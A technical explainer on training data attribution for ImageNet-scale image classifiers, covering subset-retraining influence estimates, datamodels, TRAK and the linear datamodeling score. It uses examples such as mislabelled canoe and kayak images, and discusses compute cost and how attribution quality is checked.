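# Training data attribution for ImageNet-scale image classifiers: methods, ablations and how attributions are checked

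## What training data attribution is and why ImageNet makes it hard

Training data attribution assigns each example in a training set a number for its effect on one chosen output of a trained model. For an image classifier, that output usually concerns a single picture, called the query image. Most experiments draw the query from a validation set, a collection of labelled pictures not used in training. In ImageNet, the standard large dataset for image classification, some of these labels are wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 50 validation pictures labelled "canoe" show kayaks. The training pictures with that label are mostly real canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in. If a classifier trained on ImageNet outputs "canoe" for one of the validation kayaks, the prediction might rest on the mislabelled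 kayaks in the training set, on the canoes, or on both. Training pictures from the separate class "paddle", where canoes and kayaks also appear, might have made that output less likely. An attribution method should estimate how much each training picture contributed for or against the prediction.

People want these numbers so they can trace an error back to bad data, find wrong labels, choose what to train on, or set a price on data.

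Attribution to training images is easy to confuse with attribution to pixels, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call feature attribution in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. One early feature attribution method is to cover part of the query image with a grey square, run the trained model again and record the change in its output. Repeating this over the whole image gives a saliency map, which might show that the prediction "canoe" depends on the hull and hardly at all on the water. The map doesn't show which training images led to that dependence. Finding out requires changing the training set and training again, so a single measurement takes a whole training run, while a measurement with the grey square takes a fraction of a second.

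### The dataset and the output to explain

"ImageNet" in this literature nearly always means ImageNet-1k, a subset made for a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size from 2012 onward as 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class. The validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class. The organisers withhold the labels for a further 100,000 test images, so researchers take their queries from the validation set.

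Paid online workers checked only whether each candidate picture contained the object named by one class. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one class, and some training images do too. A photograph of a desk labeled "mouse" may also contain a keyboard and a monitor, which are both ImageNet classes, so training on it can affect predictions for queries from several classes and make some of those predictions worse.

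A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into 1,000 probabilities that sum to one. Let p be the probability of the query's own label. The training loss is −log p. Either p or the loss could serve as the output to explain, but the most common choice is the margin, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds of the correct class. The margin keeps growing as p approaches one, so it still registers differences among queries that the model already classifies with confidence. If p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, the loss falls by only 0.009, while the margin rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, also used the margin because the loss can be written in terms of it as log(1 + exp(−margin)). This is the loss of logistic regression, a much simpler model for which statisticians already had a good attribution formula.

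"Correct" here means only that the output matches the dataset's label. Kisel and colleagues found that only one of the 50 validation images labeled "black-footed ferret" shows that species, and most of the others show domestic ferrets. If a model has a high margin on one of the mislabeled images, it has reproduced the labeling error, and attribution would then identify the training images that led to that error.

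Most methods also need gradients. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its rates of change with respect to each network parameter. The gradient of a training image's loss determines the direction in which a training step on that image moves the parameters. The gradient of the query's margin shows whether that move raises or lowers the margin. Much of the field relies on comparing these two gradients.

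### What a score should measure

Park and colleagues define an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set of n examples and returns n real numbers. For ImageNet, that means 1,281,167 scores per query. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reading, in which the size of a score is the strength of the influence and its sign shows whether the example reinforces or opposes the output. The sign depends on the output chosen. A training image that raises the query's margin lowers its loss, so the same image can be positive in one paper and negative in another.

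This definition specifies the format of the answer but not what the numbers should equal. Most recent work relates them to a counterfactual effect, which is how much the output would change if the model were retrained on a different training set. *MAGIC* (2025) defines attribution as the problem of predicting, directly from the choice of training data, the result of running a learning algorithm on that data and evaluating the resulting model. Scores are good if they predict this result well.

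The simplest counterfactual is the leave-one-out effect, which is the query's margin after training on the full dataset minus its margin after training without one image. Both margins depend on the seed, which determines random choices in training such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so the quantity of interest is the average effect over seeds.

Leave-one-out ignores how training examples interact, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so other targets are also reasonable. ImageNet's "planetarium" class shows the problem. In 34 of its 50 validation images, the building is the same planetarium in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. Removing any one of those training photographs leaves the others in place, so each leave-one-out effect is probably close to zero, even if removing them all would change the prediction. One way around this is to average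 an image's effect over many random subsets of the other training data, since some of the subsets will lack most of the other photographs of the building.

There are four main families of methods. Subset retraining trains many models on random subsets of the data and compares those trained with a given image to those trained without it. Influence functions and gradient-tracing methods estimate an image's effect without retraining, using gradients taken at the end of a training run or at points along it. TRAK reduces the dimension of the gradients by random projection and treats the network as a linear model in the projected gradients (Deng and colleagues count it as a variant of the influence function). Similarity methods rank the training images by how close they are to the query, usually in the network's internal representation, and do not estimate how the model would differ if an image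 were left out of training.

### The cost of a direct answer

Removing each training image in turn and retraining without it would take 1,281,167 training runs. A fast setup in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) trains an ImageNet model to roughly 63% accuracy in around an hour. At that rate, the runs would take 146 years on one machine, or 53 days on a thousand. The same retrained models could be used for every query, since each can classify the whole validation set. But 63% accuracy is low by current standards (a stronger network tested by Kisel and colleagues reached 85.6%), and more accurate models generally take longer to train.

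The larger problem is that one retraining per image would not be enough. Two runs on identical data give different margins, and removing one of the 1.28 million images will usually shift the margin by much less than changing the seed does. Suppose, for illustration, that the true effect is a tenth of the standard deviation across seeds. Averaging R runs cuts the noise by a factor of √R, so R must be 400 for the effect to be two standard errors from zero, even if the full-data average is known exactly. Doing this for every image would take about 58,000 machine-years. Some images will have far larger effects, which can be confirmed individually with little compute, but nobody knows beforehand which images they are.

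Measurements on a smaller problem support this worry. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained a small network on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes. For the median query, the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. Swapping one random subset for another changes many images, so the ratio should be far higher when only one image is removed.

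One way to reduce the computation is to measure the influence of whole classes instead of individual images. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* trained 7,540 ImageNet models, each on a random half of the classes. Each model took about 30 minutes on one V100 graphics processor, for a total of 3,770 processor-hours, which is within reach of a university group. But this gives scores only for the 1,000 classes, so it cannot distinguish the influence of kayak images in the "canoe" class from that of canoe images.

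Methods that avoid retraining are limited by storage instead. The table gives the sizes at four bytes per number. An unprojected gradient has one entry per parameter, and ResNet-18, a fairly small network by current standards, has 11.7 million parameters. The row for projected gradients assumes 4,000 numbers per image, a size Park and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

| What to store | How many numbers | Size |
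|---|---|---|
| Scores for one query | 1.28 million | 5 MB |
| Scores for all 50,000 validation images | 64 billion | 256 GB |
| Projected gradients of the training set, one model | 5.1 billion | 20 GB |
| Full ResNet-18 gradients of the training set, one model | 15 trillion | 60 TB |

The full table of scores fits on an ordinary disk, but the full gradients do not, and a method that averages over several trained models needs a separate set of gradients for each. Recomputing the gradients for every batch of queries avoids storing them, but requires going through all the training images each time. Stored gradients still have to be computed first, and *Traceprop* (2026) estimates that the preparation for a good gradient method takes one or two extra passes over the training set, often more compute than fine-tuning the model. This overhead is relatively smaller for an ImageNet model trained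 from scratch, because that training already makes many passes over the data. Stored gradients are also slow to load. In *LoRIF* (2026), which studies large language models, loading them takes around 96% of the time needed to answer a query. Projection eases all of these problems, but a smaller projection tends to give worse scores.

Much of the evidence on attribution comes from CIFAR-10 because it is practical to train thousands of models on it. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images and 100 times as many classes, and its pictures are larger and messier. A method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to ImageNet, so a figure for attribution quality means little unless the dataset and model are given.

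### Why looking at the top-ranked images is weak evidence

Checking a method by eye avoids the large amount of compute that retraining takes. Papers often print a query image beside its highest-scoring training images, and if the query is a kayak and the top five are kayaks, the method appears to work. Park and colleagues accept this as a sanity check but call it "subjective and unreliable".

Part of the reason is that similar images are easy to find in a set of 1.28 million pictures. For a query showing the Buenos Aires planetarium, almost any sensible ranking will put other photographs of that building at the top, even if it uses neither the classifier's gradients nor its training. Park and colleagues report that heuristic methods based on similarity often give convincing pictures but fail to predict how the model's outputs change when the training set does. The top images from TRAK itself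 on ImageNet also look like their queries and mostly share their class, so viewers can't tell better methods from worse ones by looking at the images.

A look-alike can also work against the query's label. Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation images with a pixel-for-pixel copy in the training set, and in every case the copy has a different class label. Training on such a copy should pull the model away from the query's label and lower the margin. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, gets only about 27% of the 797 right, against 86.5% of the rest, as calculated from its published accuracies with and without those images. Many of the 797 are hard because they plausibly fit two labels, and OpenCLIP, a model used without any training on ImageNet's labels, gets only about 44% of them right. The remaining gap between the two networks is consistent with harm from the training copies,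 but they differ in too many other ways for the gap to measure that harm. Another 269 validation images have near-duplicates in the training set, and these mostly do share a label with their match. A near-identical training image may therefore help or hurt, and only its label gives a hint as to which.

Park and colleagues ran a more direct test on CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, using a dataset of captioned photographs called MS COCO. For one query, the nearest neighbour in the model's own representation was a picture of a polar bear, and TRAK gave it a negative score. Because that score is only one method's estimate, they also tested the effect of removing training examples. For each of 100 picture-caption pairs, they removed 400 examples, less than 0.5% of the training set, retrained from scratch ten times, and measured how far the similarity between the picture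 and its caption fell. Removing the nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11 on average, while removing the examples that TRAK ranked highest lowered it by 0.36. The neighbours did matter, but a viewer who judged by resemblance would have missed the examples that mattered most. For one picture of giraffes, the most helpful training captions contained the phrase "a couple of animals", and their photographs did not always include a giraffe.

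## Measuring influence by training on many random subsets

The experiment on CLIP models took ten training runs for each group of removed examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead used one pool of 2,000 models, each trained on a different random 70% of the data, to compute an influence score for every ImageNet training image. These scores measure something close to, but not the same as, the leave-one-out effect, so later work can treat them as ground truth only to a limited extent.

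### The leave-one-out effect on accuracy

Feldman and Zhang work with accuracy instead of the margin, so all that counts about a trained model h is whether it gives the query its dataset label. For a query x with label y, the leave-one-out effect of training image i is a difference between two probabilities over seeds:

effect of i = P(h(x) = y after training on all images) − P(h(x) = y after training on all images except i)

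If 80% of the models trained with image i get the query right, and 65% of those trained without it do, the effect is 0.15. When the query is image i itself, this difference is the image's self-influence, which Feldman and Zhang call its memorization value. A value near one means models give the image its label only if they have trained on it, while a value near zero usually means the other images are enough for models to predict that label.

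Each training run classifies the query either correctly or incorrectly. Over R runs, the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√R, so reaching a standard deviation of s takes on the order of 1/s² runs. The runs on the full dataset can be reused for every image, but the runs without image i only help estimate the effect of leaving out image i. Covering all n images therefore takes about n/s² runs, which for ImageNet at s = 0.1 is 1.28 million × 100, or 128 million. This figure ignores constant factors. With them included, 25 runs per image are enough even in the worst case, but the total is still 32 million.

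### One pool of models for every image

The subsampled estimator avoids separate runs for each image.

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each with m images.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Record which training images and which validation images each model classifies correctly.
4. For training image i, split the models into those whose subset included i and those whose subset did not.
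5. For each query, take the accuracy of the models with i and subtract the accuracy of the models without i. Using image i itself as the query gives its memorization value.

All the training happens before anyone picks an image i. When m is 70% of ImageNet, each model is in the "with" group for about 897,000 images and the "without" group for the other 384,000. Every model therefore contributes to the estimate for every image, and the number of runs needed falls to the order of 1/s², regardless of dataset size.

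The comparison is fair for the same reason that a randomized trial is. The training sets with image i also differ from those without it in hundreds of thousands of other images, but these differences are random, so they average out. A slight mismatch remains, because the models without i train on m other images and the models with i train on m − 1. A strict version of the estimator would train half of the models on subsets of m − 1 images. Feldman and Zhang halve the computation by skipping this step, since one image more or less makes practically no difference.

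This method estimates subsampled influence, which is the effect of adding image i to m − 1 other training images, averaged over random choices of the other images. As the subset size m approaches the full training set size n, subsampled influence gets closer to the leave-one-out effect, but fewer models are trained without any given image. Feldman and Zhang set m to 70% of n as a compromise.

Influence measured on random subsets can differ a lot from the leave-one-out effect when training images duplicate one another. Suppose, as an idealized case, that each subset holds 70% of the training images and that models get a query right whenever their subset includes at least one of k interchangeable photographs. Adding one of the photographs then matters only if all the others are missing, which happens with probability 0.3^(k−1). Each photograph's influence is therefore 1 when k = 1, 0.3 when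 k = 2 and 0.09 when k = 3, while the leave-one-out effect is 1 when k = 1 and 0 otherwise. Even with subsets this large, each photograph of the Buenos Aires planetarium would probably have an influence near zero.

### How small an influence 2,000 models can reveal

The ImageNet pool consisted of 2,000 ResNet-50 networks, a common architecture of moderate size. Each took about 50 hours to train on eight P100 graphics processors, for a total of roughly 800,000 processor-hours, about 200 times the total for the class-level study described earlier (on older processors).

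Each training image is in about 1,400 of the 2,000 subsets, give or take 20 or so, and absent from about 600. If a fraction p₁ of the models with the image and p₀ of the models without it get the query right, the standard error of the estimated influence is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/1,400 + p₀(1 − p₀)/600)

The standard error is largest when both fractions are one half, where it equals 0.5 × √(1/1,400 + 1/600), or about 0.024. Feldman and Zhang's proven general bound is 0.049 for the same settings, because it covers the strict version of the estimator and allows for unlucky draws of the subsets.

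Feldman and Zhang call an influence high if it is at least 0.15, about six standard errors above zero. The margin has to be wide because they search so many pairs. With 50 validation images per class, ImageNet has about 64 million pairs of a training image and a validation image from the same class. Even if no training image had any influence, probably none of those pairs would reach 0.15 by chance.

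An influence of 0.02 is harder to detect. For a query that half of the models get right, it is less than one standard error and can't be distinguished from zero. For a query that 99% get right, the standard error falls to about 0.005, so 0.02 would be convincing for one pair picked in advance, but not for the highest-scoring of 64 million pairs. If a prediction depends on hundreds of training images that each contribute a little, these estimates will mostly miss them.

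### What the ImageNet estimates show

Feldman and Zhang wanted to test the "long tail" theory that Feldman had proposed in 2019. According to this theory, a large share of natural images belongs to rare kinds, each with only one or a few examples in the training set, and a model can classify a rare kind correctly only by memorizing its examples. Nothing in the data distinguishes a useful rare example from a mislabeled image, so training has to fit both.

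About 32% of the ImageNet training images, some 410,000, have an estimated memorization value of at least 0.3. Retraining without them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing an equal number of random images. As a group, the memorized images therefore contribute more to accuracy than average, but the gap of 0.8 points is modest for a third of the dataset and rests on five trials. Among images with values near one, Feldman and Zhang found unusual views alongside ambiguous and mislabeled pictures. A wrong label doesn't guarantee a high value, though. Each kayak among the "canoe" training images should score low, because a model trained without it still learns the wrong label from the other kayaks.

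Feldman and Zhang looked for individual training images that affect individual validation images. They selected pairs of training and validation images with the same label in which the training image had a memorization value of at least 0.25 and an influence on the validation image of at least 0.15. ImageNet has 1,641 such pairs. They include 1,462 validation images, 2.92% of the validation set, and 1,298 of these are paired with only one training image. At most 1,641 training images therefore meet both thresholds, compared with about 410,000 that have substantial memorization. This may be partly because the validation set has only 50 images per class, so a rare training image has few that it could help classify.

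The same-label rule excludes influence between images with different labels, so none of the 797 differently labeled copies that Kisel and colleagues found could enter this list, however much harm they do. Feldman and Zhang take the 1,298 single-influence cases as support for the long tail theory, which predicts many rare kinds with a unique representative in the training set. The threshold weakens this support. In the idealized case above, three interchangeable supporters of a query each have an influence of 0.09, so all three drop out of the list. Single images therefore predominate partly because of how the estimator divides credit.

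Feldman and Zhang report that the largest influences, those above 0.4, almost always link near-copies or pictures from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the selected influences are lower, and those pairs look very alike but mostly come from different series. The largest values therefore mainly reflect how people collected the images, and the middle range is better evidence about rare kinds of image.

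Duplicates within the training set lower each other's estimated memorization, because a model can learn the label from either copy. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) concludes that self-influence alone may give a poor account of memorization when near-duplicates are present, and recommends examining how all training examples influence a target. If an ImageNet photograph has one exact copy under the same label, training on random 70% subsets would give it a memorization value of at most about 0.3, even if models could not learn its label from any other image.

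### Checks made only on CIFAR-100

Feldman and Zhang tested the reliability of their estimates on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 tiny training images in 100 classes, rather than on ImageNet.

Feldman and Zhang tested the selection by repeating all of it with new subsets and new seeds. Two pools, each of 2,000 models, gave 1,095 and 1,062 high-influence pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. Most of the disagreement probably concerns pairs close to the threshold, where a little noise can push an estimate to the other side. They chose 0.15 as the threshold because the two lists agreed well there, and then used it for ImageNet too. The ImageNet pool was the same size, so a single estimate should be about as precise. But the share of pairs that recur also depends on how many true influences lie near 0.15, and nobody has measured that on ImageNet.

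They also compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet on CIFAR-100. The memorized images and high-influence pairs overlapped strongly across architectures, and the estimates differed more between networks whose accuracy differed more. On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 reached only about 73% accuracy when trained on the full dataset. If the same pattern holds on ImageNet, its estimates would fit a network with 85% accuracy less well than one with similar accuracy.

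In their most demanding check, Feldman and Zhang removed every training image that belonged to a high-influence pair (1,015 at most, about 2% of the dataset) and trained 100 new models on the rest. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the 888 images account for nearly all of that loss. The new models weren't used to select the pairs, so chance errors in the original estimates can't explain the fall. Both sets of models were also trained on nearly all of the data instead of 70%, which shows that the influences persist in larger training sets. Because the images were all removed together, the check doesn't show whether each one has the effect that the estimator assigned to it.

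### Datamodels

Counting right and wrong answers discards much of what a trained model reveals. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, kept the random subsets but turned attribution into a regression problem. For a given query, every trained model supplies one data point. The input is a list of zeros and ones marking which training images were in the subset, and the output is the model's margin on the query. A datamodel is a linear function that predicts the output from the input:

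predicted margin = θ₀ + (sum of θᵢ over all images i in the subset)

The weight θᵢ is the attribution score of image i. Ilyas and colleagues define the margin as the raw output for the correct class minus the highest raw output for any other class. The margin is close to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the correct class, when a single wrong class has most of the remaining probability.

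The fit minimizes the average squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, |θᵢ|. This penalized regression, known as the LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero, which fits the expectation that a query depends on only some of the training images. λ is chosen separately for each query, using models held out from the fit. A fit without the penalty on 300,000 models predicted new outcomes less well than a fit with it on 10,000.

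The regression takes little compute compared with the training runs that feed it. *DsDm* (2024), a later paper on choosing training data, notes that this procedure converges on the true linear weights given enough trained models, but that training those models takes a lot of compute. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the data and another 2.85 million on subsets of other sizes. Each half-data network took 17 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, so the 300,000 took about 1,400 processor-hours.

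Their paper covers CIFAR-10 and a set of 21,404 satellite images, but not ImageNet. It used 300,000 models, or six per CIFAR-10 training image, and the same ratio on ImageNet would require 7.7 million. Training them would take about 440 machine-years, even with the fast ImageNet setup described earlier, which takes half an hour to train a model on half the data. Fewer models might be enough, because the amount of data required for a sparse regression doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of possible inputs, but nobody knows how many fewer.

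A datamodel and Feldman and Zhang's estimator use different procedures to estimate nearly the same quantity. In random subsets, the presence of one image is almost unrelated to the presence of another, so an image's regression weight is close to the average output with it minus the average output without it. Ilyas and colleagues prove that with subsets of half the data and unlimited models, ordinary least squares and the difference in accuracies agree up to a constant factor. With a limited number of models, the two differ greatly. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Its last column is the rank correlation between the outputs predicted from the scores and the outputs of trained models.

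| How the scores were estimated | Models | Output used | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | right or wrong | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | right or wrong | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | margin | 0.213 |
| Sparse regression | 100,000 | margin | 0.320 |

Seed noise in the actual outputs probably lowers all four values. The largest improvement comes from switching to the margin, which quadruples the correlation without more training. The first row is the closest to Feldman and Zhang's setup, yet it uses over twelve times as many models as their ImageNet pool, on a far smaller dataset. Their ImageNet scores would therefore almost certainly fail to predict how a model trained on a new random subset behaves. Such a prediction adds up hundreds of thousands of scores, each with its own error. Feldman and Zhang wanted to pick out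 a few very large scores, which is much easier.

### Whether either estimate is ground truth

Both methods are strong candidates for the reference against which to check methods that need less compute, because they train a network on each subset instead of approximating how it learns. Random assignment removes systematic errors from the difference of averages, and training more models reduces the random error. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimator as "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences".

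A reviewer for the NeurIPS 2020 conference noted that the subsampled estimator seemed to produce different values from the direct one, and that the authors justified it with a bound on the variance. That bound limits how far an estimate strays from the subsampled influence, but it doesn't cover the gap between the subsampled influence and the leave-one-out effect.

Influence estimated by training on random 70% subsets may differ substantially from true leave-one-out influence on the full dataset. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 models trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3% accuracy, against about 76% with all of it. A random 70% subset also contains fewer images similar to each rare image, so a model usually depends more on the rare image itself. The estimate that 32% of ImageNet images are memorized applies to models trained on these smaller subsets, and the share under true leave-one-out is probably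 lower.

Ilyas and colleagues show that subset size affects the attributions. For a typical picture, such as an airplane against a blue sky, large subsets nearly always contain enough similar pictures, so the output hardly varies and no single image gets much weight. Small subsets sometimes lack the whole group, and the weight is then spread across its members. For an unusual picture that depends on two or three training images, large subsets isolate those images better. For one CIFAR-10 query, datamodels fitted on 10% subsets identified a set of near-duplicates that those fitted on 50% subsets missed. Some researchers prefer to average over all subset sizes, which gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. These are all legitimate counterfactual quantities, but none is right for every purpose.

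Ilyas and colleagues tested how well the estimates carry over to the full dataset by removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from CIFAR-10, retraining, and comparing the change in margin with the prediction of datamodels fitted on subsets containing half the data. The correlation was 0.96. This correlation pools many queries and group sizes, so it partly reflects that removing more images does more damage, and the smallest group had ten images. Together with Feldman and Zhang's removal check, this is good evidence that the estimates extrapolate for groups of images on the CIFAR datasets. There is no comparable evidence for single images on ImageNet.

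Both methods also average over models. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the class of models a training procedure might produce, not any particular network. Someone who wants to know why one existing classifier labeled a kayak "canoe" will learn how training images shift that outcome on average across random seeds. The cause may be different in that particular classifier, especially if similar networks give different answers for the same image.

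Each influence estimate is ground truth only for the subset size and training procedure used, averaged over random seeds. Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet values can serve as ground truth in this sense for large influences, but they are too noisy for smaller ones. A method that uses less compute isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with them on a small influence.

### Later use of the estimates

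Feldman and Zhang offer their results for download as *ImageNet Pre-computed Memorization and Influence Value Estimates*, with the list of high-influence pairs, so other researchers can use them without repeating the 2,000 runs. Much recent work, however, reuses only the CIFAR-100 memorization values. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) evaluates a new score against the published CIFAR-100 values. It trains its own ResNet-50 without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), but Feldman and Zhang trained their models with it, so the score and the published values come from different training procedures.

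Several other papers propose substitutes for the memorization value that take less computation. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up an image's loss over a single training run, reasoning that a model takes longer to fit an image that it has to memorize. They report that this takes four orders of magnitude less computation than the retraining approach. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses this substitute, describing the computation needed for the original as prohibitive. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* uses gradients instead and claims to reduce computation by up to five orders of magnitude, with a high correlation to Feldman and Zhang's values. These substitutes give one number per training image, which can flag the image as unusual or mislabeled but doesn't identify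 the queries that it affects.

Researchers have independently recomputed the estimates for smaller problems. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reran the estimator for different architectures and numbers of classes, with a guaranteed variance below 0.016. That allows a standard error of up to 0.13, while Feldman and Zhang's bound allows up to 0.049 for the ImageNet estimates. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recomputed the CIFAR-100 memorization values with a different architecture, WideResNet-16-4, and plotted their distribution beside the original one. Similar distributions would not show that the same images score high in both. The paper also tested another measure, how well a network can learn random labels for its training images, and found no correlation with Feldman and Zhang's values, so different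 papers may use "memorization" to mean different things. No independent recomputation for ImageNet seems to have appeared by October 2026, and the published influences still come from one pool of models and one architecture.

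## The linear datamodeling score

Feldman and Zhang's influence values can test an attribution method on the 1,641 large effects they selected. But a method returns 1.28 million scores for every query, and nearly all of the effects behind them are too small to measure individually. Park and colleagues proposed testing the scores in bulk by summing the scores of all the images in each random subset and checking whether the sums predict how models trained on those subsets behave. They called this measure the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. According to Vary and colleagues, it has since become the standard metric for attribution methods.

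### Definition and a small example

The calculation for one attribution method has five steps.

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the images.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its margin on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the images in it. This sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the m predictions and the m margins.
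5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many queries, using the same trained models, and average the correlations.

The Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the subsets. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a training set has four images, and a method gives them scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2 for some query. Four models, each trained on two of the images, give the margins below.

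| Images in the subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Observed margin | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | −2 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The method puts the top two subsets in the wrong order. With no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and m is the number of subsets. Here D is 2 and m is 4, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, calculated without measuring the effect of any single image.

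Suppose the average margin over seeds is a constant plus a sum of fixed effects, one for each image in the subset. If all subsets have the same size, the Pearson correlation between predictions and margins across all possible subsets equals the correlation between the method's scores and the true effects across all training images. LDS therefore estimates how well the full list of 1.28 million scores matches the full list of true effects, but it does not give the effect of any individual image.

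The effects of training examples don't add up exactly. The best linear approximation to them is an ideal datamodel, fitted to an unlimited number of retrained models. The correlation between predicted and actual margins is then the product of two others, one between the scores and the ideal datamodel's weights, and one between the ideal datamodel's predictions and the actual margins. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.8, the result is 0.4. Seed noise in the margins lowers it further. The highest average LDS that Park and colleagues report on ImageNet is about 0.19, and that figure alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from bad scores, non-additive effects or noise.

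### The usual protocol and its cost

Park and colleagues draw 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and train five models with different seeds on each. They average the five models' margins, compute the correlation for each of 2,000 random validation images, and report the mean with a 95% confidence interval from resampling the subsets. They describe this protocol for every dataset in their evaluation, including ImageNet. Their appendix gives the ImageNet training settings (a modified ResNet-18, trained from scratch for 15 epochs) but doesn't list a different number of subsets, seeds or validation images.

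The protocol takes 500 training runs. All queries and methods can share them, so comparing ten methods takes no more retraining than testing one. The published timings imply about 17.5 minutes per ImageNet model on one A100 graphics processor, or six days for all 500. The same number of CIFAR-10 models would take about four hours. Six days is feasible only because the ImageNet network is small and trains quickly. At the speed of Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 runs, which used older hardware, 500 models would take about 200,000 processor-hours.

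Other researchers have changed the numbers to suit their budgets. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) kept the 100 subsets but used between 5 and 100 seeds for each. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also used 100 subsets, but only 100 queries. Its reference outputs for GPT-2, a small language model, took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 subsets with three seeds each, and *GraSS* (2025) used 50 subsets. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 CIFAR-10 models, with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets, and published the outputs.

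A protocol with fewer seeds leaves more noise in the margins, which pulls LDS toward zero, so the same attribution scores can get a lower LDS in one paper than in another. The subsets used for evaluation also have to be new to the method. A datamodel has far more than 100 weights, so it could fit the margins of 100 subsets perfectly, and testing it on those same subsets would be meaningless.

### Additivity

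Summing the scores assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members. Park and colleagues point out that most attribution methods already make this assumption. Shapley values and datamodels are additive by construction, and influence functions are additive because they use a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a linear function of the weight given to each training example. Some researchers have added second-order terms for groups and found that these predict the true effects better, so assuming additivity measurably reduces accuracy.

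Duplicates can sharply limit how well an additive method predicts the margin. In the idealized query with k interchangeable photographs, having one of them in the subset is enough for a high margin. The best additive prediction is the number of those photographs in the subset. With half-size subsets, its Pearson correlation with the margin is 1 for a single photograph, 0.82 for two and 0.40 for five. No additive method can do better, however accurately it models the network. A low LDS on a query like the Buenos Aires planetarium may therefore reflect the data more than the method.

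The choice of output also affects additivity. Suppose that removing a certain group of images lowers the margin by 2, whatever else is in the training set. If the margin was 6, the loss rises by 0.016, and if it was 0, the loss rises by 1.43, so the effect on the loss depends on the other images. This is one reason why Park and colleagues attribute the margin, which earlier experiments and theory had found to be close to linear in the choice of training data. The Spearman correlation can tolerate some curvature, because a loss that always falls as the margin rises ranks the subsets in exactly the reverse order, but it can't correct for interactions that change the order.

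On CIFAR-10, the removal test by Ilyas and colleagues is good evidence that summing the attributions of individual training examples predicts the effect of removing them as a group. The highest LDS that additive attributions can reach on ImageNet is unknown, because nobody has fitted a datamodel there with enough retrained models to get close to the ideal one.

### The choice of subset size

Someone who asks why a classifier labeled a kayak "canoe" usually has in mind a change to the training set much smaller than half of ImageNet (about 640,000 images), such as removing the mislabeled kayaks.

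Half-size subsets are popular because they make effects easy to measure. If a subset includes each image with probability α, the variance that an image contributes to the margin is proportional to α(1 − α), which is largest at α = 1/2. If the subsets held 99% of the data instead, this variance would be only 4% as large, while the seed noise would stay about the same.

Random halves of the training set also have similar compositions. An ImageNet class with 1,300 training images contributes about 650 to each subset, with a standard deviation of only 18. If the training set contained 20 photographs of the planetarium, a random half would omit all of them about once in a million draws. A sample of 100 subsets would therefore almost certainly not include one where the prediction collapses because all 20 are missing. LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random changes spread across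 the training set. A high score doesn't guarantee that the method will also predict the effect of deliberately removing a cluster of similar images.

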